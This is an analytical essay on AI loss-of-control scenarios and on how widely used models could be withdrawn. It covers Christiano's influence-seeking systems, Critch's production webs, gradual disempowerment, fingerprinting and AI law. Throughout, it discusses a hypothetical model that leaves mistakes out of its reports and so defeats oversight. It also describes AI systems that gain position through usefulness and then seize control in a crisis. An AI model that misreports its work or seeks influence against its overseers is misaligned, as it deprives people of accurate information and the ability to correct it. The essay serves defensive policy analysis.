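Attempts to withdraw widely used AI systems have had mixed results. Stable Diffusion 1.5 soon reappeared after its removal, but ChatGPT users gave up GPT-4o and the Pentagon gave up Claude. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a much more extreme situation on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk. In his scenario, people have delegated most work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees and no longer have another way to get it done. The AI systems could stop them from going back. Counting those systems, almost everyone doing anything in the world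 would also oppose the change. That may describe an economy that runs on AI well, but people still do most of the work in today's economy.

### What losing control would require

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a useful standard for the last premise. People are permanently disempowered if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Influence here means being able in practice, through institutions, to shape what AI systems aim at, challenge important decisions and change the arrangements for using AI. People could lose this influence while remaining numerous and prosperous.

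By this standard, the office model as described so far does not come close to removing human control. It harms patients and hides the harm, but a parliament that found out could hold an inquiry, pay for replacements and fine any clinic that kept the old version. If a hundred times as many clinics used the model, it would do a hundred times as much damage, but parliament could still act, so wide adoption alone does not amount to loss of control.

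The standard doesn't specify whose influence counts. If a few hundred executives and officials kept control while everyone else lost it, nearly all people would be disempowered, even though humanity as a whole would not be.

### Christiano's two stories

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two scenarios in which people might lose control without a sudden takeover by one powerful AI. Both assume that nobody has solved *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

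In one scenario, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure, so the gap between the measure and what people want grows. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was any good. Similarly, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and it can reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints.

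For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the world becomes more complicated, they need AI to do this too, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they are also getting richer, and experts disagree about whether things are going well. A country that slows its adoption of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is heading, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that control has been lost.

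Suppose a health ministry monitors its clinics through reports that the office model writes. After the clinics adopt the model, recorded errors fall, so the ministry concludes that care has improved and pays for more clinics to use it. The model's flaw now hides the evidence that would justify withdrawing it, which makes it much easier for the harm to become a loss of control.

The ministry could still count deaths and emergency admissions, and patients could complain to newspapers. The flaw would defeat oversight only if this evidence also passed through the same model or one with a similar fault. Christiano's story requires this across most of society, and nothing on that scale has happened so far.

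Christiano's other story is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because scoring well gets it deployed. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. Once influence-seekers exist, they are hard to remove, because favouring systems that seem nice rewards them for seeming nice.

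Systems that seek influence first gain it by being useful and looking harmless. They spread through demand, and for a long time this may be indistinguishable from the spread of a good product. Then a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, which puts others in situations their training didn't cover, and they fail too. In the confusion, the influence-seekers have more to gain from controlling what is left than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano calls this a *correlated automation failure*. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and their automated forces don't carry it out.

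A commenter on Christiano's post objected that readers tend to imagine these stories without robot armies. If most military force is automated by then, misaligned systems will control it, and people could not regain control even if they were united. Such systems could therefore gain their position through demand and keep it by force.

The second scenario requires an AI that seeks influence, whereas the office model only behaves badly in one respect. There is no public evidence that GPT-4o, or any popular open-weight model, has sought influence in this way in ordinary use.

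### A hundred failures a week, or ten thousand at once

Many systems might also fail together for reasons other than influence-seeking. Suppose people are running 10,000 copies of a model, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given week. If the copies fail independently, about 100 fail each week, and the number rarely goes below 70 or above 130, so organisations can plan for the failures.

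If every copy instead responds to the same trigger, which has a 1% chance of turning up in any given week, the average is still 100 failures a week, but all 10,000 copies fail together in about one week out of 100 and none fail in the other weeks. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. Someone who tested a single copy could not tell the two situations apart, because that copy fails in 1% of weeks in both.

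Shared ancestry matters because copies of one model have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will tend to make the others fail too. The input might be an unusual date, a new insurance form or a piece of text that everybody pastes in during the same week. Fine-tuned derivatives respond less uniformly. If fine-tuning had removed the weakness from 70% of the copies, there would be 3,000 failures that week instead of 10,000.

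Unrelated models help more. If there were ten groups of 1,000 copies, each with its own trigger, at least one group would fail in about one week out of ten, but the chance of all ten failing in the same week would be practically zero. The smaller, more frequent failures would also give people warning and some practice at recovering. However, models from ten companies may not be independent if the companies use similar training methods or train on each other's outputs.

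A shared flaw can also defeat the checks meant to catch it. According to Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness*, when similar AI agents fail together, they all confidently reach the same wrong answer, and an observer may be unable to tell this from genuine agreement. Suppose a clinic has a second AI check the office model's reports for omissions. An unrelated model might miss 10% of them, but another copy of the office model may miss nearly all of them and falsely reassure the clinic.

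A mass failure is still not a loss of control. If all 10,000 copies broke down at once, the clinics would be badly disrupted for a week, but they would write their reports by hand and restart. In Christiano's story, people can't recover because they depend on automation for almost everything and because the failing systems hold on to their positions. Shared ancestry makes the initial shock larger, but it doesn't create either of those conditions.

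### Critch's production webs

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, emphasizes competition more than the characteristics of any one AI system. In the main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. The software soon does most of the managing itself, and firms that hold back from using it lose business. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and utilities find it quickest to deal with each other. Eventually they form a "production web" that can run without inputs from the rest of the economy.

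People benefit at first because goods become very cheap. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the firms, since competition cases mostly depend on showing harm to consumers. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. In one version, citizens ask their governments to shut down the web, but that would mean a civil war against the firms and everybody who depends on them. Later the firms no longer need to keep people happy, and they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

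Critch tells the story several times with different details. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one version and after them in another, and banks are either left behind or automate themselves. The ending is always the same, because competitive pressure drives the process whoever carries out each step. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process* and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, so the group reaches the restaurant even if different people lead at different times.

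If Critch is right, the developer of the office model might achieve little even by recalling every copy. The clinics would still be competing for the same contracts, so they would buy the next model that made their reports look finished.

Critics have objected that the story contains ordinary misaligned AI. If each firm's AI did what the shareholders wanted, it is hard to see why it would keep producing things that no shareholder wants. It could also tell the board what was happening. Defenders reply that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. A board might start by meeting its automated chief executive every week to correct its course. When rivals drop such meetings to move faster, the board drops them too, although every board would prefer that none of them did. The freight brokers who stopped checking their model's work were in the same position.

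Much then depends on how large an advantage a firm gains by neglecting human interests. Critics think that looking after people would cost an automated economy so little that firms could do it and remain competitive. Defenders accept this for the long run but think that ruthless firms could pull ahead early, before anyone had agreed on limits. No one has good data on this, and the answer probably differs between industries, since a chatbot company may gain a lot by flattering its users but an airline has nothing to gain from unsafe planes that crash.

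### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the account that depends least on faulty AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems rely on people, for example to do the work and pay taxes. This reliance is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI ended it, people would also find it harder to steer these systems.

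People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence as customers. The change could start before AI can do a job, because firms and young people don't want to invest in skills they expect AI to replace.

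States also depend on productive citizens for taxes, and on soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies might become similarly unresponsive, and automated police would make protest less effective.

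Culture has had a safeguard too, because an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas without people, a harmful ideology could survive the communities it ruins.

These problems can make each other worse. A government might tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income to help replace lost wages. But the state would then no longer need its citizens, who would depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less say, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which AI outbids them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs. The researchers think the process could become effectively irreversible, even if each AI system follows its instructions.

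Gradual disempowerment can therefore happen without the office model's flaw, but the flaw could speed it up. Sharma and colleagues suggest how this might work. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If these teams win business because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will drift away from what people want. Customers would cause this drift by choosing the better service. This is a forecast, not something Sharma and colleagues observed.

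*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in general and points out that they assume, explicitly or not, uninterrupted technical progress in AI. This assumption matters for gradual disempowerment because an institution stops needing people only once AI can do nearly everything it needs them for. For example, a health ministry that still relies on its nurses has to listen to them, even if AI writes all the paperwork.

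### Critics of gradual disempowerment

The most detailed published criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI after all or end with a few people holding most of the power.

The economic objection is that if wages disappear, income will go to the humans who own capital, including the AI systems. Their AI can invest the money for them, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems themselves earn. Society would become very unequal, but humans as a whole would not lose power. People with money would still decide which culture sells. The heads of a few governments and AI companies would have every reason to keep control, and they would have truthful AI to warn them if they were about to lose it.

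Defenders answer that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them, so people without wages depend on the state far more than before. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing. People can also hold formal power without real control. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, though he has little say in how the government spends them. A government's AI might likewise serve the institution more than the person nominally in charge. The British example also supports the critics, because kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I was executed, and later kings had good reason to remember that.

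The defenders argue that culture shapes what people want, so having the money to choose doesn't guarantee that people choose well. This seems to be one of their better arguments, and the experiments in which flattery made people more eager to return to a chatbot modestly support it.

The two sides also disagree about what "aligned" means. Defenders mean AI that does roughly what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. They think people could still lose power in a world full of such systems. Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment in that world than about AI that seeks power, and guesses that all humans losing power after the technical problem of alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

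Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the argument, which closely resembles spread by demand. In this scenario, about 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for particular markets. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, so sellers put less effort into making AI truthful. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as not caring about anything more than 20 years away. Some still want truthful AI and can buy it, but they object to the whole industry and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected, but less so than the risk from power-seeking AI.

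| Route to losing control | Does it need misaligned AI? | What people lose | How demand contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: society gets what it measures | Yes, but not AI with hidden ambitions | Reliable knowledge of how things are going | People choose systems that score well |
| Christiano: influence-seeking systems | Yes, with aims of their own | The ability to recover from a crisis | Useful systems gain important positions |
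| Critch: production webs | Disputed | The ability to stop or redirect companies | Firms automate to keep up with rivals |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | No, though critics disagree | Their value to institutions, and so their influence | Organisations replace people with cheaper or better AI |

The office model already has the kind of misalignment the first row requires, but it would need ambitions of its own to fit the second. In the last two rows, its flaw worsens damage caused mostly by pressures that would exist without the flaw.

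### Whether this is mainly a problem for laboratories

Many researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI safely even if it may be misaligned, have seen loss of control as mainly a problem inside the leading AI companies. The most capable models appear there first and open-weight models lag behind, so the companies should encounter dangerous behaviour before anyone can download a model capable of it. That would give everyone else time to prepare.

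Critics of this view argued in 2025 that the warning might never come or might not help. A company could keep an alarming discovery to itself, and experts disagree about what would count as alarming. If other companies keep publishing weights, one capable model is enough to give the whole world access. Governments would have less than a year to respond if the lag between closed and open models stayed as short as it had been. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, came close to the best closed models and surprised almost everyone. A ban would have to be worldwide, and decades of laws against pirated films suggest it would be hard to enforce. Meanwhile, some people would run powerful open models without any precautions.

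Control researchers reply that they can study precautions for willing developers without expecting every developer to be careful. They also argue that the world is safer if some developers, preferably the most powerful, keep their models under control, even if others don't. Those models could defend against attacks by misaligned ones, compete with them for resources and help with safety research.

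This is a good reply when a misaligned system attacks someone. It is less helpful for the office model, because the clinics chose to use it and there is no attack to repel. A well-controlled AI could still look for mistakes missing from patient records, or win the clinics over by doing the same job better. But it would then have to succeed in the same market where the flawed model did well.

A model's lag behind the best ones is less reassuring here as well, because a model that spreads by demand doesn't need to be capable of escaping, only good enough for people to buy. Many of the models in daily use are well behind the best. Keeping the weights private doesn't solve the problem either, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed. Even a careful laboratory with the strongest model in the world can release a misaligned system that spreads by demand if it measures the wrong thing.

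### What could keep the harm within bounds

None of the four routes has been completed anywhere, so the case for the last premise rests on reasoning about a far more automated world. Sceptics can point to several existing limits on the damage from bad products.

Variety among the copies of a widely used model can limit the harm from a flaw. People fine-tune, merge and replace models all the time, so the copies are unlikely to stay identical for long. This makes a simultaneous failure smaller and gives people unaffected systems to compare with the faulty ones. It helps less against a slow flaw, such as failing to mention mistakes, because two versions can omit different mistakes in different styles and still mislead the same ministry.

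Markets and courts also punish harmful products. Davidson argues that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly, while those who use it well will gain status and be copied. These pressures should work against a chatbot that ruins its users' marriages, but they work less well against the office model. A patient who gets the wrong treatment may never connect it with a sentence the office model left out, and a court can't award damages for an injury that nobody has traced to the model.

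Perhaps the sceptic's best argument is that people can repair a gradual problem. Unlike a sudden takeover, it gives them time to study what is going wrong and use better AI to fix it. Davidson even suggests that this is a reason to leave most of the work for later. Millions of AI systems could be working on alignment while the slow scenario unfolds, so moderate misalignment may not last. Either the systems are honest enough to make progress, and each generation helps to align the next, or they are so badly misaligned that the danger is really power-seeking AI.

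The office model's flaw falls between those two possibilities. A research assistant that leaves its own mistakes out of its reports could make a failed safety method look successful, even though it isn't sabotaging anything. Davidson considers AI of roughly this kind, which collects its reward without really helping, and thinks people would probably notice because it wouldn't try to stop them from improving their oversight. That seems right if they check some of the work by other means. If the same flawed systems did both the research and the checking, it would be a mistake to count on the flaw being fixed.

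The pace of change matters too. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) argues that people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will set the speed at which AI transforms society. It builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to other transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. If hospitals, courts and ministries are equally slow to hand over authority, people will have more time to find a flaw before much depends on it.

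However, the slowness that delays an institution's adoption of a flawed system can also delay the system's removal. A health service that takes five years to adopt the office model may also take five years to get rid of it. Even the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude.

Besides pointing to slowness, Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability, though one that needs serious reform. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect competition to displace institutions that insist on keeping people involved. Each could be right about different institutions. A freight broker can lose business to a faster competitor, but a court has no competitor that could take its cases.

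Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on aligning every model or stopping models from spreading. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and think it should become central. For the clinics, resilience could mean keeping staff who can write a report without the model, and a second source of records that doesn't pass through it. Clinics with both could use a flawed model for years and still stop as soon as someone proved what it was leaving out.

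## Measures that could keep withdrawal possible

Developers, hosting sites and regulators can also prepare for a withdrawal, but they have fewer options as time passes. Before release, the developer holds every copy and can still decide not to release the model. After release, someone has to find the copies and persuade their operators to give them up.

### Releasing a model in stages

With *staged access*, a developer gives a model to a few users first, then to more, and decides at each stage whether to continue. The developer of the office model could host it for ten clinics and compare its reports with complete records. If all went well, the developer could host the model for anyone who wanted it, and then publish the weights, the only stage it could not reverse.

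Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It first gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own software. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia were among them, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. Anthropic later released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. The purpose was to prevent misuse, so the programme provides little evidence about whether staging would reveal misalignment.

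A trial stage can miss misalignment. OpenAI gave its sycophantic update to a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, and those users liked it. A trial helps only if someone measures the right thing, which for the office model means checking its reports against records it didn't write.

Staging also delays sales and favours those who get access first. CEPS objects that Glasswing's early places went to companies "already large enough to be in the room", while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access. A cautious developer gains time only until its rivals release comparable models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

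Early users should get the model through the developer's servers rather than as a file. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights leaked within about a week.

### Testing the versions other people will make

Developers can also test a model after making changes its users are likely to make. The developer of the office model might fine-tune it on medical notes, legal letters and customer enquiries, compress it to four bits per weight, and merge it with other popular models. The developer would then ask each version to report on work containing planted mistakes, and count the mistakes each report left out.

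The number of versions matters. If 5% of ordinary derivatives turn out badly, the chance of finding at least one bad one among n tests is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

or about 64% with 20 versions and 95% with 60. This assumes that the test versions resemble those people will really make, which is hard to know in advance.

Such tests would probably find problems. In the comparison of over 200 fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models described earlier, fine-tuning raised some misalignment scores and lowered others, and other research suggests that compression can bring out dormant flaws. But no developer is yet on record as having avoided a bad release by running a large set of these tests.

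Fine-tuning costs little compared with training a model from scratch, so most of the expense would be checking the results. A large company could afford 60 careful evaluations, but a university group might reasonably object that the requirement would stop it from publishing anything. The developer could instead publish its tests for firms that adapt the model to run, though nothing would make those firms run them.

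The developer still has to fix any problem a test reveals. The Singapore Consensus describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Filtering can keep a model from learning how to make a weapon, but the office model learned its habit from how reviewers scored its reports, so the developer would have to change the scoring.

### Finding a model's relatives

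After release, a developer that finds a flaw needs to know which other models might share it. Declared lineage is a poor guide, as many records are missing or wrong. *Fingerprinting* compares the models' weights instead. modelDNA, the tool built by Bin Adil and Aamir, does this as follows:

1. It reads the start of the model's file, which lists the tables of weights and their sizes, and works out which small pieces it needs. For a typical model of 15 gigabytes, it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes.
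2. It samples about half a million weights from each type of table. The positions depend only on the table's role, layer and size, so it samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape.
3. It compares the sample with stored fingerprints of 37 base models. One measure is how closely the sampled weights match. Another is how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer. The tool also compares some small tables in full. For a selection of layers, it compares a mathematical summary of the weights that survives if someone shuffles or rotates them.
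4. It combines these measures into a probability. When one is unavailable, it uses the average for unrelated models.
5. It reports a relationship at a probability of 0.90 or more, and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive but not conclusive.

This works because fine-tuning and compression usually change the weights very little. A four-bit copy of the model Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The hobbyist's laptop version of the office model should therefore be easy to recognise.

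Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on real models whose makers had documented their parentage. It picked the right parent from eight candidates in all 13 scored cases. True relationships scored at least 0.94, and the 107 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.66.

These results are excellent, but the test was very small. Zero errors in 107 pairs is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.8%. If the true rate were 1%, comparing all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face with the office model could produce about 29,000 false matches. A match is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error the tool can make, and accept more missed relationships to make one less likely.

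The tool can also estimate how much each model contributed to a merge if it has a list of candidates. For one merge of three models, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. However, it found no match for a model whose makers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48. It also can't detect distillation, which copies no weights, so it would miss the rival firm's model. Other researchers have shown that someone who wants to disguise a model can defeat fingerprints once thought robust.

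Fingerprinting also requires the file, and the clinics' software firm keeps its version private. A test that uses only a model's answers could help. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried an existing test of this kind, which recognised 146 of 160 true derivatives and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. A customer could in principle run such a test on the firm's product, though the firm's instructions and filters might distort the answers.

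### Which model came first

Suppose the developer finds the same flaw in two related models. If one is the parent of the other, the flaw probably started in the parent and may also be in other models derived from it. Most fingerprints can't show which model is the parent, because they measure similarity, which is the same in both directions. Li and colleagues solve this by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

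Each model's weights can be pictured as a point on a map. If one child model lies a mile east of its parent and another lies a mile north, the directions from the parent to the two children are 90 degrees apart, and their overlap, measured by the cosine of the angle, is 0. From the eastern child, the parent lies to the west and the other child to the north-west, so the directions are only 45 degrees apart and the overlap is about 0.71. To tell which of two models is the parent, the method measures the overlap from each and picks the model with the lower value.

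Real models have billions of dimensions instead of two, and separate training runs rarely move a model in the same direction. In the tests, the overlap averaged 0.02 from parents and 0.55 from children.

The tests covered 176 language models in 16 families. With a single witness, the method got the direction right in 95.3% of 1,542 comparisons. Averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4%. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the original model in all 16 families. The method was less accurate at telling a parent and child from two siblings, scoring 82.4% where guessing would give 50%. Errors were most likely when the child had changed much less than the witness, so a very light adaptation of the office model would be among the harder cases.

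Li and colleagues assume that the model's family is already known, and they haven't tested the method against people who tamper with the weights. They scored it against what developers had declared on Hugging Face, so any false declarations would have affected the scores. The whole evaluation of language models took about eight hours on one graphics card, so computing power is no obstacle. Deciding who would run these searches routinely and warn the operators they found is harder.

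### Reports from operators

Fingerprints can show where a flaw might have spread, but operators are the first to see the harm. Suppose 1,000 clinics use 20 differently named derivatives of the office model, and each clinic finds one odd omission a year. Each will probably dismiss it as a slip. If the clinics reported the omissions to a shared register, it would have 50 reports about each product, which might still look like ordinary errors. If the register also recorded which model each product was derived from, it would link all 1,000 reports to the office model.

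The Singapore Consensus recommends incident reporting, but most existing reporting duties fall on developers. In the EU, for example, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's AI Act, its main AI law, also requires organisations that use "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a proposal to delay the rules for high-risk systems, possibly until December 2027.

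Under the act, a serious incident involves harm such as death, serious injury to someone's health, or a breach of fundamental rights. A sentence missing from a referral letter would rarely qualify unless someone traced an injury to it. A useful register would have to accept much smaller problems, which would mean more paperwork and false alarms. Clinics might also fear that a report would be used against them in court. Aviation rules address a similar fear by giving pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes.

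### Making it easier to stop

When a model is withdrawn, the useful measures are advance notice, a period when the old and new models are both available, replacements that people will accept, more than one supplier, and practice at doing without the model. The removals of 2025 and 2026, including one that began in June 2026, provide some evidence on most of these.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 pm and that it had to disable both models for every customer. McCann (2026) explains in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way of getting round Fable's safeguards,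 so the order again concerned misuse. Access returned on 1 July.

| Removal | Notice | Available replacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | GPT-5, which many users disliked | OpenAI reversed it within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Two weeks | Newer models that OpenAI had made warmer | Users lost access on schedule |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Six months | None at first on classified networks | Complete after 220 days |
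| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | Anthropic's other models | Access returned after 19 days |

The two attempts to retire GPT-4o suggest that it helps to give users notice and keep the old model available alongside its replacement for a time, although OpenAI had also improved the replacement by the second attempt. The June suspension of Fable 5 shows that a company can remove a hosted model in hours without notice or overlap. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

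The harm continues during the notice period. In the earlier example of 1,000 groups of clinics that, together with their patients, each lose $500,000 a year, six months' notice costs $250 million and two weeks' notice costs about $19 million. The right period therefore depends on how harmful the flaw is. If the model's weights are open, notice also gives people time to save copies.

The cases of GPT-4o and Claude at the Pentagon both support having an acceptable replacement ready. The developer of the office model could avoid rebuilding the flaw to please users by asking clinics to compare old and new reports with the omitted mistakes marked, so that clinics don't simply choose the tidier reports.

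The Pentagon's reliance on Claude slowed the model's removal, which is the best evidence for using several suppliers. A second supplier means extra contracts, training and testing, which a small clinic may not be able to afford. It also helps only if the second supplier's model doesn't have the same flaw as the first's. Fingerprinting can show whether two products share a base model, but not whether one learned from the other's outputs.

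In a *rehearsed removal*, an organisation switches a model off for a day to see what stops working. None of the removals described above was planned as a rehearsal, but OpenAI's failed attempt in August 2025 served as an accidental one, because it showed the company what users would miss. Banks in the EU already have to do something similar under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required them to have tested plans for leaving technology suppliers that support critical functions.

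Such a plan could change whether clinics keep a flawed model. In an earlier example, a group of clinics kept one because switching would cost $600,000 and save only $300,000 over three years. If the group had kept its old forms, tested a second model and practised working without the first, switching might have cost $200,000. The group would then have switched out of self-interest, and its patients would have avoided $1.2 million in missed treatment. But preparation also costs money and most of the benefit goes to patients, so many clinics would prepare too little unless an insurer or regulator required it.

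### What the laws reach

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

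This power has applied since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it prefers to talk to providers first and may use its formal powers if that isn't enough. But it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law, under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Christoph doubts that the Commission's AI Office has enough staff for its new duties, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

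It is uncertain whether the power covers existing copies. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's site, defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. If courts apply the same meanings to models, a recall would cover copies that clinics already have. But the Commission can make its request only to the provider. The developer of the office model could take down the files and write to the operators it knew of, but it couldn't disable a copy on a clinic's own computer.

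Derivatives are even harder to reach. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a modified model. The Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, treat the modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, by a common rule of thumb. If the original took 10²⁵, the threshold is roughly 80,000 times that amount, so the clinics' software firm would not count as a provider of the model.

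The firm does provide an AI system, however, and national authorities can order the recall of a system that presents a risk. They could remove the office model from clinics one product at a time, if they knew which products contained it. The hobbyist would be harder to deal with, because the act mostly covers commercial supply. CEPS notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but anyone could still download the weights. It recommends imposing duties on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The experience with Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests this would help only if the sites also looked for new uploads of the same files, which fingerprints would make much easier.

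California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires transparency. Large developers of the most computationally intensive models must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. A developer might therefore have to report harm done by someone else's copy of its model, if it learns of the harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Neither law lets officials order a recall or requires developers to be able to stop copies they don't control.

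An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, contained a shutdown clause. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and its derivatives. After supporters of open models objected, the clause covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the clinics' copies would have been exempt. The bill would also have required large data centres to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

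### The dispute over open weights

If the law can't reach copies of a model after publication, one option is to restrict publication, because developers can't take back weights once they are released. The Singapore Consensus describes the risks of open-weight models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. If sufficiently capable models were available only through their developers' servers, a known operator would again have authority over every copy in use. Restriction wouldn't help anyone notice a flaw sooner or make stopping less disruptive, but it would restore most of the other assumptions behind a shutdown plan.

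In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) replies that restriction addresses the wrong step, because the dangerous one is often fine-tuning, which customers can do to many closed models too. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers overcame the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. This is a good argument about how harmful versions arise, but it is less convincing about withdrawal, because the altered version of a closed model stays on the company's servers, where the company can switch it off.

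Gomes also expects restrictions to drive people towards unsupervised tools and foreign suppliers. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Both examples show that people get round bans, but neither involved a ban on open weights. A clinic would probably be more likely to comply than a smuggler, because it could lose its licence.

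Independence is a more serious concern. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Other countries can download a model and adapt it to their languages and laws, but can't easily train one. They might fear a repeat of the Fable 5 suspension, when an order from one government cut off customers everywhere. CEPS notes that Europe had no say in the suspension. The central control that makes a hosted model easy to withdraw also lets one company or government withdraw it from everyone else, for good or bad reasons.

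Restriction would also reduce research and competition. Outsiders could no longer examine a model without its developer's permission, and small firms would have to build on a larger rival's service. Clinics would then have fewer alternative suppliers when a model had to be withdrawn, which could make withdrawal more expensive.

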